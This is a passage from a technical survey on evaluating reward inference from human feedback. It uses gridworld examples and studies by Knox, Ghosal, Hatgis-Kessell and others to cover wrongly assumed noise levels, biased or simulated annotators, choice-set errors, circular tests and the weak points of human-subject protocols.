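Another score measures how well the learned model predicts unseen choices. This doesn't require an assigned reward, so it works for real people whose wishes nobody knows. But good prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour. For example, the constant that equal-length segments cannot reveal changes no predicted choice but can keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. Conversely, a learner with the right reward and the wrong β plans perfectly but misjudges how often the person will make mistakes.

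### Why closeness to the true reward is a poor score

Experimenters who know the assigned reward are often tempted to measure how close the learned reward is to it. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) examines this practice in human-robot interaction research. Common measures in that field include the squared error in the weights and alignment, the angle between the learned and true weight vectors.

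In one example, a robot drives at constant speed along curves. The user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, with a weight of 0.5 on each. One estimate of these weights is 0.4 and 0.6, and the other is 0.6 and 0.4. Both are equally far from the true weights by either measure. In one planning problem, the first estimate lowers the return by 0.08 and the second lowers it by 0.52. With the goal in a different place, the first lowers it by 0.17 and the second doesn't lower it at all.

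Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that the lost return can be arbitrarily large, no matter how small the angle is. To see why, suppose a strip of grass is 100 squares long, walking around it takes 100 extra moves at −1 each, and the true extra penalty is 1.1 per grass square. A learner that estimates the penalty as 0.9 sends the agent across the grass and loses 10 points.

In their numerical experiments on three robot tasks, the correlation between alignment and reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. They drew the estimates at random instead of running a learning method. A real learner's estimates should get closer to the truth as feedback accumulates, so the correlation could be different. Ghosal and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem with a real learner. When the learner assumed too low a β, the squared error in its rewards rose, but its lost return hardly changed.

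### Scoring on new maps

Lost return can also miss errors in the learned reward, because it is measured on only one map. Suppose the learner estimates the grass penalty at 30 when it is really 3. On the map where it learned, the agent takes the detour and scores perfectly. On a new map, the detour is 12 moves longer than the path across two grass squares. The agent still takes the detour and loses 12 points for the extra moves, while crossing the grass would lose only 6, so it scores 6 points less than the best route.

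Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that near-perfect performance on a training problem guarantees nothing about performance on a test problem. In their experiments, the correlation between training and test performance averaged 0.44 and 0.48 for the driving tasks and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. They recommend testing on several problems, possibly chosen to be difficult for the learned reward.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because some differences between reward functions never affect a decision there. The paper's method first picks environments that rule out different wrong rewards, then picks the feedback to collect in each. With the same amount of feedback, it lost less return on held-out environments than a teacher that spread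 the feedback uniformly.

Such a test requires a learned reward that can be applied to the new map. A reward for each colour or type of square carries over directly, but a separate reward for each position carries over only if the rewarded positions stay where they are. With per-position rewards, the experimenter can therefore move the walls or change the slip chance but not rearrange the squares. The result on the worst map is worth reporting alongside the average, because an average over many easy maps can hide one very bad result.

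### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong β

In 2022 Ghosal and colleagues used this loop to measure how much the assumed β matters. Their maps were 10 × 10, with squares in four colours, a goal in the bottom right corner and a 10% chance that a move went wrong. Each reward function was a vector of four numbers, one per colour, scaled to length 1. The learner planned with the average of the 1,000 candidate reward functions, weighted by how likely it believed each one to be.

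During calibration on four known reward functions, the learner chose the β that made the simulated person's answers most likely, with an average error of only about 0.05. It then received five pieces of feedback about a hidden reward function. Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted learner with a default one that assumed β = 1 and one that knew the true β.

When people were much noisier than β = 1, the fitted learner clearly beat the default one and came close to the learner that knew β. When people were more reliable than β = 1, the default did little harm. The grass map can show why overestimating reliability does so much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person minds the grass and has a true β of 0.1, so they pick the detour about six times in ten. A learner that assumes β = 1 multiplies its odds in favour of the right hypothesis by about 8 after each detour but divides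 them by about 49 after each mistake. After six detours and four mistakes, its odds have fallen by a factor of 18, so more feedback makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

With the correct β of 0.1, the same ten answers raise the odds by a factor of 1.6. In the reverse error, the person's true β is 1 and the learner assumes 0.1. Ten detours in a row, which are quite likely from such a person, then raise the odds by a factor of about 17. The learner's estimate moves in the right direction, but more slowly than it would with the correct β.

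Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that when the person chooses perfectly, the true reward fits the choice at least as well as any other reward, whatever β is assumed. This claim is too strong, because if the true grass penalty is 3 and the person takes the detour, a penalty of 30 fits slightly better at β = 1 by making the detour more probable. Their practical advice to err on the low side when assuming β doesn't depend on this claim.

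### Short-sighted people and optimists

Some real mistakes are systematic rather than random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Short-sighted people discounted later rewards too heavily. Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it. Others cared too much about the most intense moment of an episode. Each simulated person chose noisily according to their distorted values.

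When the learner used demonstrations, fitting β helped with people who were short-sighted and with those who focused on intense moments. For people with both biases, normalised regret was 0.37 for the default learner, 0.11 for the fitted learner, and 0.05 for a learner that was given the exact biases. Fitting β made no difference for optimists.

A short-sighted person undervalues distant rewards, so their options look closer in value than they are. Their choices then resemble an unreliable person's, and a low β describes them fairly well. An optimist might walk along the cliff edge every time because they expect never to slip. A low β is wrong for this person because they behave consistently, but a high β makes the learner conclude that they don't mind the cliff.

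Measurements of the fit support this account. The fitted β for short-sighted people stayed almost the same across reward functions, so calibration on four reward functions carried over to a fifth. The fitted β varied much more for optimists. Under strong optimism or pessimism, no candidate reward function came close to fitting the behaviour at any β.

With very short-sighted people (γ = 0.1), the fitted learner did worse than the one that knew the bias, even though the noisy-rational model matched the behaviour closely and β was stable. Almost every candidate reward function matched the behaviour equally well. Checking only the quality of fit would miss this problem, but measuring lost return shows it immediately.

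### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that a demonstration, in which the person picks one route out of thousands, is more informative than a comparison when the person is reliable. When the person is unreliable (low β), the best comparison was more informative than a demonstration, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback.

This is because a very noisy demonstrator picks almost at random from all the routes, and most routes reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the experimenter can leave those out and offer only two routes that differ in something important. But the experimenter has to guess what to ask about. If the person cares about one of many possible things, most comparisons will be about something else, and the person will answer at random. In a small constructed example, demonstrations overtook comparisons at around β = 1,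 but that value depends on the number of things the person might care about and the number of uninformative routes.

The assumed β matters most when the learner chooses its own questions. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with β = 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. The default learner assumed β = 1 for both and often asked for the wrong kind of feedback. Using the right β to choose the questions mattered more here than using it to interpret the answers. Interpretation mattered more in another setting, where the default β was too high for every kind of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable. The common recipe of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons is therefore not always best.

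Larian and colleagues compared types of feedback under different budgets, treating the feedback as free of errors and measuring how many reward functions remained possible. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the fewest, because each one implies that the chosen move was at least as good as every alternative in every state along the route. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest, because they can rank any two routes, including ones that no good demonstrator would take.

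### A check on seven real users

Ghosal and colleagues then ran the same test with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The learner fitted β on four of the rewards and tried to infer the fifth, for 35 trials in all.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. The agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route took on each colour.

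Fitting β gave significantly better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and for a learner that chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly. This pattern matches the simulations. The 35 trials come from only seven people and are not independent, so the p-values are probably too low. The study also made demonstrations artificially hard, so it can't show how large the gap would be with an ordinary interface.

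### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A learner might be able to work out a person's biases from data when nobody knows them in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on random 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns a reward function into behaviour, then searched for the reward function that would make the network reproduce the person's actions.

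This is impossible without further assumptions, because a person who pursues a reward perfectly behaves exactly like one who pursues its opposite and always makes the worst choice. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way on all similar maps. They also assumed either that the learner knows the reward on some maps or that the person plans almost perfectly.

The table gives the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column averages over perfect demonstrators, five kinds of biased ones, and noisy versions of all six.

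| Learner's model of the person | Perfect demonstrators | Noisy demonstrators | Average over all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, network planner | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Noisily rational, network planner | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Learned from maps with known rewards | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Perfect, exact planner | 98.1 | 8.7 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues stress that using a network loses some reward. With perfect demonstrators, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and a learned one about 87%. The last row shows, however, that the exact planner did far worse when demonstrators were noisy, because it assumed that they never made mistakes. The table also supports the advice about β. Compared with the correct assumption, treating noisy people as perfect lowered the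 result by 82 percentage points, while treating perfect people as noisy lowered it by 13. For a small grid, where exact planning takes little compute, the results favour an exact planner with a fitted β over a learned planner, at least until there is evidence of a bias that β can't account for.

The same experiment shows why accuracy at predicting actions is a poor substitute for return. One variant trained the network and the reward together from random initial values. On new maps with different walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrators' actions, more than any other method, but planning with its learned reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum return. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the actions and earned 98%. High accuracy is difficult even with the right reward, because many squares have several equally good moves. The variant's return was probably poor because its network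 and reward had adapted to each other, which made the reward useless to any other planner.

These results are from 2019, and the method needed 8,000 demonstrated policies, far more than any group of participants could supply. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) first estimate the values Q\* and then obtain the reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state, which takes much less computation than planning again for every candidate reward. They have used this method on grids and two Atari games, but it still assumes noisy rationality, so it doesn't address unknown biases. The method of Kim and colleagues doesn't assume noisy rationality, but it requires a stated limit on each demonstrator's errors.

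### Assuming the wrong options

A learner can have the right β and the right planner and still be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, used four 20 × 20 grids with lava to measure how this error affects the return. The simulated person demonstrated the best route from one list, while the learner interpreted it as a choice from another. The experimenters drew 24 pairs of lists for each kind of mismatch and compared the learner's return with the return it would have achieved had it known the person's list.

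When both lists contained the best route, the average loss was close to zero, whichever list was longer. Extra options on the learner's list made the learner less confident on average, and missing options made it more confident. Either change could help or hurt. Swapping the two lists turns every loss into an equal gain, so the effects cancel over many random pairs.

The losses came when the best route was on the learner's list but not on the person's. The average loss was 0.23 if the learner's list also contained everything on the person's list, and 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, if each list had routes that the other lacked. In that worst case, the person picked the better of two terrible routes, and that route was the worst one on the learner's list, so the learner concluded that the person wanted the opposite of what they actually wanted. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch,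 so reporting only medians would have hidden the problem.

Freedman and colleagues also simulated a mistake that a real person might make. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people may do when they hear the word "goal". The learner's list included another route, which avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person demonstrated a long route through some lava, and the learner inferred that the person had rejected the safe route. The loss was 0.67.

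These results suggest leaving a route off the learner's list if the person may not have noticed it. Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, so the results apply to that kind of feedback. Comparisons largely avoid the problem of unnoticed options because both options are on the screen. Newer methods still have this problem. Larian and colleagues, for example, interpret each piece of feedback as a choice from an assumed set.

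### Circular tests

Every simulated test must assume some model of people. If the method assumes the same model, the test is circular, because the method will look good as long as it has enough data and the code works.

In a 2025 study by Elahi and colleagues, an agent on an 8 × 8 grid had to collect three coins and reach a goal while avoiding a danger square. A simulated person scored each episode on a scale of four or six levels. The scores were drawn from a softmax formula, which makes each level exponentially more likely as a weighted sum of the episode's features rises. The learner estimated the weights of that same formula from the same features, such as which coins the agent had collected and how far it ended from the goal. It was also given the slip chances. The learner could therefore represent the hidden reward exactly, and the errors in the scores matched its assumptions.

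Such a test shows that the algorithm can find a good policy when its assumptions hold, and roughly how much feedback it needs. Elahi and colleagues ran 6,000 episodes in each of 20 repetitions. A failure would have been even more informative, because a method that can't learn under ideal conditions has little chance with real people. The test can't show whether people's scores follow the formula.

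Elahi and colleagues recognised this problem and replaced some of the scores with random ones. Learning slowed as the share of random scores rose. This check is useful but mild, since uniformly random scores mostly dilute the information. A person who believes the agent never slips makes errors in the same direction each time, and more data won't average them out.

A test can also be circular because of where the simulated annotators make errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses grids with traps that offer a tempting reward of 4. Its three simulated annotators report the true reward plus noise, and the method uses their disagreement as a measure of human uncertainty. One annotator's noise is five times larger on traps than elsewhere, so the annotators disagree most exactly where a cautious agent needs a warning. Real annotators might all rate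 the traps highly, and their agreement would then give the agent no warning.

A better test generates feedback from a model that the method doesn't assume. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, did this on a 5 × 5 grid where 40% of moves were reversed. Besides noisily rational people, they simulated people whose answers depended on the order of the two routes. The return of a baseline that fitted a reward under noisy rationality dropped from 1.80 to 1.72, which is within the margin of error.

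That result is limited evidence of robustness because the two models of people are very similar. If one route is better by 1 point, noisy rationality with β = 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing it. The alternative model gives 75% if the better route comes first and 71% if it comes second. Before relying on a robustness check, an experimenter should compare the two models' choice probabilities on the questions used in the experiment.

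Larger departures are easy to program. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) simulates people who sometimes give the wrong answer and people who give less weight to either the earlier or the later part of a segment. On a grid, an experimenter could add someone who overlooks the detour or praises every step on the path. Simulated people are most useful when they make errors that no value of β can reproduce.

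The amount of feedback should be realistic too. If a person took ten seconds to watch and score each episode, the 6,000 episodes that Elahi and colleagues used would take almost 17 hours. For each policy update, Zhang and Ying simulated 1,000 people who each judged 1,000 pairs of routes, for a total of a million answers.

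## Collecting feedback from real people

Simulated people can show whether a method works when its assumptions about feedback hold, but testing those assumptions requires real participants. In the usual experiment, participants learn an assigned reward, give feedback according to it and take a test of their understanding of the task. The experimenter then drops data from participants who misunderstood the task, infers a reward from the remaining data and scores that reward. The 2022 delivery study by Knox and colleagues follows this protocol, and a later experiment reused its grid to influence how people answer.

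### The delivery grid, step by step

A van drives around a town of 10 × 10 squares. Reaching the destination gives +50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the episode. Every other move has a reward of −1 on white road or −2 on brick. A coin on the square adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van passes, but a coin at most raises a move's reward to 0, so the van can't gain reward by driving in circles. If it tries to drive into a house or off the map, it stays put and still gets the negative reward for the road surface. From every square, the best plan is to drive to the destination.

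Knox and colleagues designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most squares. Many real tasks are like this, and this design also makes the test harder for any model that assumes people recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and received $5 for about 20 minutes. The instructions avoided the words "reward" and "return". Instead, they gave every reward in dollars and told participants that the van should make as much money as possible. Between pages of instructions, participants drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules. They finished with two episodes on the map used in the experiment.

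Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of short segments in random order and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers.

The map allows nearly 30 million pairs of three-move segments, so the experimenters had to select a sample. They sorted the pairs by how much the two segments differed in partial return and in how far they improved the van's position, then drew from the whole range, including many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different segments. In a second round they added pairs in which one segment ended early, because a learner that assumes partial return needs these to fix the constant discussed earlier. About a fifth of the final data came from this round.

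At the end, participants took a quiz of seven questions. Some required more than remembering the rules, such as whether it is ever a good idea to drive into a roadblock (it is, if the way round is long enough). Of the 143 participants, Knox and colleagues excluded 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 and another 35 who had at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

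### Segment regret

The formula given earlier for segment regret applies to maps without slips. The general version adds up what each move gives up compared with the best move available at that point:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

The delivery grid has no slips, so the simpler formula is enough there. It subtracts the partial return and the value of the last state from the value of the first state.

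Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the agent is five moves from the goal, so V\* is −5. Two moves towards the goal have a partial return of −2 and end where V\* is −3. Their regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two moves away from the goal also have a partial return of −2, but they end where V\* is −7, so their regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

The regret model predicts choices by using negative regret instead of return in the noisy-rationality formula. At β = 1, it predicts that people prefer the two moves towards the goal 98% of the time, while the partial-return model predicts 50%.

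On the delivery grid, the two models can make opposite predictions. For example, two vans start from the same square. The first makes three moves towards the destination on plain white road, for a partial return of −3. The second drives onto a coin one square off the route, back again, and onto the coin once more, for a partial return of −1. With β = 1, the partial-return model predicts that 88% of people prefer the second van. The regret model predicts that 88% prefer the first, because the first van has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 2.

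The models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and the gridworld is deterministic. An experimenter who shows only such pairs can't tell which model people follow, but doesn't need to know.

Knox and colleagues prove that regret makes the reward identifiable. They assume that people compare every possible pair of segments repeatedly and choose the one with lower regret more than half the time. The answers then rank all the segments. Regret can't be negative, and it is zero only if every move in the segment is a best move, so these segments rank highest. Every best move in every state appears in at least one of them, so the top of the ranking determines all the optimal policies. A learned reward that reproduces the answers must rank the same segments highest, so it has the same optimal policies.

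The argument doesn't depend on whether or how people make mistakes, and it holds even if the learner doesn't know γ. But it guarantees the right policies only for the environment where people made the comparisons.

The regret model also needs more computation, because calculating regret under a candidate reward requires the best policy for that reward, and the learner considers thousands of candidates. As a shortcut, Knox and colleagues solved the map in advance for many random reward functions, kept 70 of the solutions, and estimated the value of each state from whichever stored policy did best there.

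### Which model predicts people's answers

Knox and colleagues scored each model by its average cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the participant's actual answer. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. They used the best-fitting reward scale for each model and tested the model on answers held back from the fitting. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57.

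These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret, so neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because the loss for an answer of "same" can never be lower than 0.69 under this formula.

Another analysis compares the models more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3, which partial return alone can't explain.

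Knox and colleagues also fitted a model with a free weight for each part of regret, which lowered the loss to 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the value of the final position had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting position −0.53. Pure regret would give 1 and −1, and pure partial return would give 0 for both. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the money it made on the way. But they gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret does, so they gave too little credit for good driving to a van that began in a bad place.

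### How much feedback the learner needs

To see how much data each model needs, Knox and colleagues split the 1,812 preferences into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced a near-optimal policy, meaning a normalised return above 0.9. With 18 to about 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. Its return was statistically significantly higher for parts of 36, 91, 181 and 362 preferences, but not for parts of 18 (p = 0.08). The average participant supplied 36 preferences, so the choice of model matters most when feedback comes from a few people.

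The partial-return learner's good results with plenty of data depended on the few hundred well-chosen pairs from the second round. With only the 1,437 preferences from the first round, it had a normalised return of −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while the regret learner scored 0.999. Removing only the pairs with early endings from the full data set gave the same two scores.

Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same reward rules. The regret model performed at least as well as the partial return model at every data size. With subsets of 91 and 362 preferences, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often as the regret model.

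The regret model may have won because it describes people better or because answers based on regret contain more information. Simulations suggest that the extra information is at least part of the reason. Each learner received answers generated by its own model, so both models described the simulated person perfectly. After 30 answers, the regret learner was near-optimal on 83 of 100 maps and the partial-return learner on 73.

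### Changing how people answer

If people's answers don't fit a learner's assumptions, the experimenter can change the learner or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change the answers in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly on the delivery grid. They kept the assigned reward the same and influenced only how people turned it into preferences. They showed people the relevant statistic, trained them to use it, or reworded the question, and compared each group with a control group.

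The table gives the share of answers that match a target model, which always picks the better segment by its own measure. In the last column, "better" means that a learner using the target model reached near-optimal performance more often than it did with the control group's answers.

| What the experimenters did | Target model | People (treated / control) | Matching answers (control → treated) | Significant shift to target? | Learned reward |
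|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the statistic | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% → 75% | Yes | Better |
| Showed the statistic | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% → 76% | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, same grid | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% → 76% | Yes | Worse |
| Trained people, same grid | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% → 75% | Yes | Better |
| Trained people, second grid | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% → 86% | Yes | Better |
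| Trained people, second grid | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% → 73% | No | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% → 65% | Yes | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% → 69% | No | Better |

The screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret, which participants knew as "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use the number, but many evidently did. These numbers can be calculated only if the reward is already known, so showing them tests how far people can be influenced and is not a practical method.

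*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, showed five volunteers each segment's return as a tiebreaker for difficult pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They had received a description of the task, whereas the delivery participants had practised with the exact rewards. With only five volunteers, the result is better treated as an example than as a measurement.

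Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" (partial return) or the "biggest possible final score" (partial return plus the value of the final position). The second measure ranks segments the same way as regret here, because both segments in a pair started from the same square and moves were deterministic. Participants practised on pairs from other maps, with feedback on their answers, and then judged 50 pairs without help. For these 50 pairs, they had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned. Because the training and the wording of the question changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

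People trained to use partial return gave answers that matched the partial-return model much better than the control group's did, but the learner that assumed this model inferred a worse reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the choice of segments caused this. They had picked moves at random to imitate ordinary data collection, so the data lacked the pairs that a partial-return learner needs. To check, they added 50 computer-generated answers about pairs in which one van reached the destination early and the other was still driving. The partial-return learner then did better on every data set, so the missing pairs were at least part of the cause.

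A closer match between people and model therefore isn't enough. People who judge only the money made within a segment ignore where the van is heading, which may be the information the learner lacks. An experimenter who wants to steer people toward a model should first simulate that model's answers to the planned questions and check that a learner can recover the reward from perfect answers.

In real applications, an experimenter can't train people on the task itself with a known reward, so training has to carry over from a practice task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the delivery grid and then asked them about a spaceship on a grid with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret had no measurable effect.

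They blame mental fatigue. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), people trained in regret rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those trained in partial return. The regret group was also less confident that they could work out the statistic. These differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. The control group already matched the regret model 73% of the time, and even training on the same grid had brought people to only 75%, so there may have been little left to gain.

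The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Rewording this as "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return by a modest but significant amount. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" did not move them significantly towards regret.

This second wording should matter more when good decisions can turn out badly by chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore added tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, and reran the experiment with 10 people per group. The wording about decisions again had no significant effect, and the share of answers that matched regret fell from 66% to 61%. Another group was asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them count lucky and unlucky outcomes. Their answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. Experimenters evidently can't predict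 the effect of a wording by reading it, and should try it on a few people first.

### Weak points of the protocol

In all of these experiments on the delivery grid, participants follow a reward they were given. This makes scoring possible, but it means the experiments only measure how people translate a known reward into answers. People with wishes of their own may be unsure about them, change their minds, or care about something that no reward on squares can express. Participants' own views can also affect their answers. Hitting a sheep costs $50 in the instructions, but some people may dislike hitting one for reasons unrelated to money, and the experimenter would count this as an error.

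The same design is common outside grids. In the robot study *CRED* (2026), participants compared pairs of robot paths after reading that the robot could cross grass but that this might use more energy. The experimenters chose the instructions to define a true reward, then checked the learned reward against it. The instructions gave the direction of the grass penalty but not its size, so two careful participants could disagree about whether the robot should take a long detour around the grass.

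The exclusion rules also depend on knowing the right answer. Researchers couldn't exclude participants for preferring a collision with a sheep if the study were meant to find out whether people mind such collisions. The sheep rule also removes careful people who make a single mistake. Someone who clicks on the wrong side 2% of the time and sees ten pairs with a sheep has an 18% chance of exclusion. The people who remain look more reliable than the population, so an estimate of β from their answers will probably be too high for real use. Of the 85 people who passed the quiz in the 2022 study, 35 failed the sheep rule, so the unfiltered answers must have been much noisier.

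Exclusions can also make groups differ. In the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group trained in partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained in regret. They replaced everyone they removed. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but after such uneven removal the remaining control participants may be more select. The training may have helped people pass the test. That would be a benefit, but the comparison would then mix it with any change in how people judge segments.

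An experimenter can reduce these problems by fixing the pass mark in advance. Both delivery studies set it after looking at the distribution of scores. Reporting the results with and without exclusions would show how much the exclusions change them. Some checks don't need a right answer. For example, the software can show the same pair twice with the sides swapped and count how often people contradict themselves.

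Another weakness is that each group had only 9 or 10 people. Each person gave about 50 answers, and the significance tests treated every answer as if it came from a different person. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably too low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvements in the learned rewards by looking at the curves, without a significance test. On the second grid, the learned reward improved after regret training even though people's answers had not moved towards regret, which suggests that some of these improvements may be due to chance.

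### Asking people to write the reward themselves

If people can learn a reward function in a few minutes, perhaps they could write one, and nobody would need to infer it. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this with fifteen people who were mostly new to AI. The participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a driverless car collecting a passenger. They described each task both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by filling in a table of points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true. Software then computed the best behaviour under each table and checked it against the video.

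Participants made 45 attempts with each method and got 21 reward tables right but only 8 goals. Most of the wrong goals included steps along the way. For example, people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. The advantage of rewards disappeared when the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true. With this highlighting, five participants got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 reward tables right. In another version, 15 people gave points only for facts, not actions, and two thirds of the goals and two thirds of the rewards were correct.

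Most people found goals easier than rewards. Writing rewards took 149 seconds on average, compared with 82 for goals, and people rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4.

A separate group of 15 people read a finished goal or reward table and picked the matching behaviour from three videos. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. This supports the teaching stage of the delivery study, because it suggests ordinary people can read a small set of rewards and predict what an agent will do. But the tasks had only six or seven facts and no chance events, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

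The case for letting people write the reward is weaker. More than half of the tables in the main experiment were wrong. A table only had to reproduce the behaviour in a single video to count as right, and it wasn't tested on new maps. The study didn't include comparisons or corrections, so it can't show whether inferring the reward from feedback would have worked better.

### Asking people to judge the result

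As a final check, participants can also say whether their feedback improved the agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people do this in *Assessing Policy Updates*. They recruited 308 people and kept 280 after removing those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant feedback. The grid had lava, a goal and balls in three colours. Participants learned the assigned reward: 4 for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 per step. They took a quiz and played three practice episodes.

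In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the moves they would have made differently. Instead of inferring a reward, the software picked the policy that most often matched all the corrections so far from a small set trained in advance. Participants in three of the four groups then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The fourth group saw no demonstration and always received the new policy.

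In that fourth group, 74% of the updates improved the agent's score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% improved its average over 18 boards. Participants knew the reward and corrected the agent in good faith, but they corrected one board at a time, and a policy that fits those corrections can be worse on other boards.

Whether people noticed that an update had made the agent worse depended on which board they watched. One group watched both policies on the board they had just corrected. When an update had made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly only 42% of the time, accepting most of the harmful updates. Another group watched a board where the two policies' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 73% of the time. Their agents also scored higher on average than those of the group without demonstrations (9.8 compared with 8.1).

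People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration. Those who saw the familiar board felt they better understood how their feedback had changed the agent. A participant's approval is therefore a poor substitute for measuring lost return, especially when they have seen the agent only on the training map.

Solomon and colleagues chose the more revealing demonstration by using the assigned reward to find the board with the largest difference in score. A designer who doesn't know what the person wants can't do that. They could instead pick the board where the two policies' routes differ most, which doesn't require a reward, but the experiment did not test whether this would help people as much.

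## Telling what people want from what they believe about the grid

A person who judges a route considers what they want and what they think will happen along the way. Most reward inference methods assume that the person knows the true dynamics. When someone avoids a cliff edge because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, these methods attribute the choice to a dislike of edges or to random error.

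### Two explanations for one detour

On the earlier map with the hole, the short route passes one risky square and has a return of 6, the safe detour has a return of 4, and a fall loses 110 points. Suppose the ground is firm. Ann knows this, but she minds standing beside a hole as much as 5.5 extra moves. Ben doesn't mind the edge, but he believes the agent slips there 5% of the time, and 5% of 110 points is also 5.5.

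Both value the short route at 0.5 and the detour at 4, so at β = 1 each picks the detour 97% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds between the two explanations multiplies those odds by 0.97/0.97 after every detour, so the odds are still even after a thousand detours.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this problem, compares it with physics. Evidence can never change the relative odds of two physical theories that always make the same predictions, but this is harmless because a physicist can use either one. With preferences it matters, because the agent has to act on one explanation. If it works for Ben and concludes that he dislikes edges, it makes two needless moves on every trip, and on other maps it would accept a detour of up to five extra moves. If it works for Ann and concludes that she only fears slipping, it walks along the edge on firm ground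 and loses 3.5 points by her standards.

A different map can sometimes help. If the hole is shallow and a fall loses only 20 points, Ben's expected loss drops to 1 and he picks the detour only 27% of the time. Ann still picks it 97% of the time. A single choice of the short route then favours Ben's explanation by about 25 to 1. But someone who knows the ground is firm and dislikes only the edges of deep holes would switch routes just as Ben does, so the new map can't distinguish the two.

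### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

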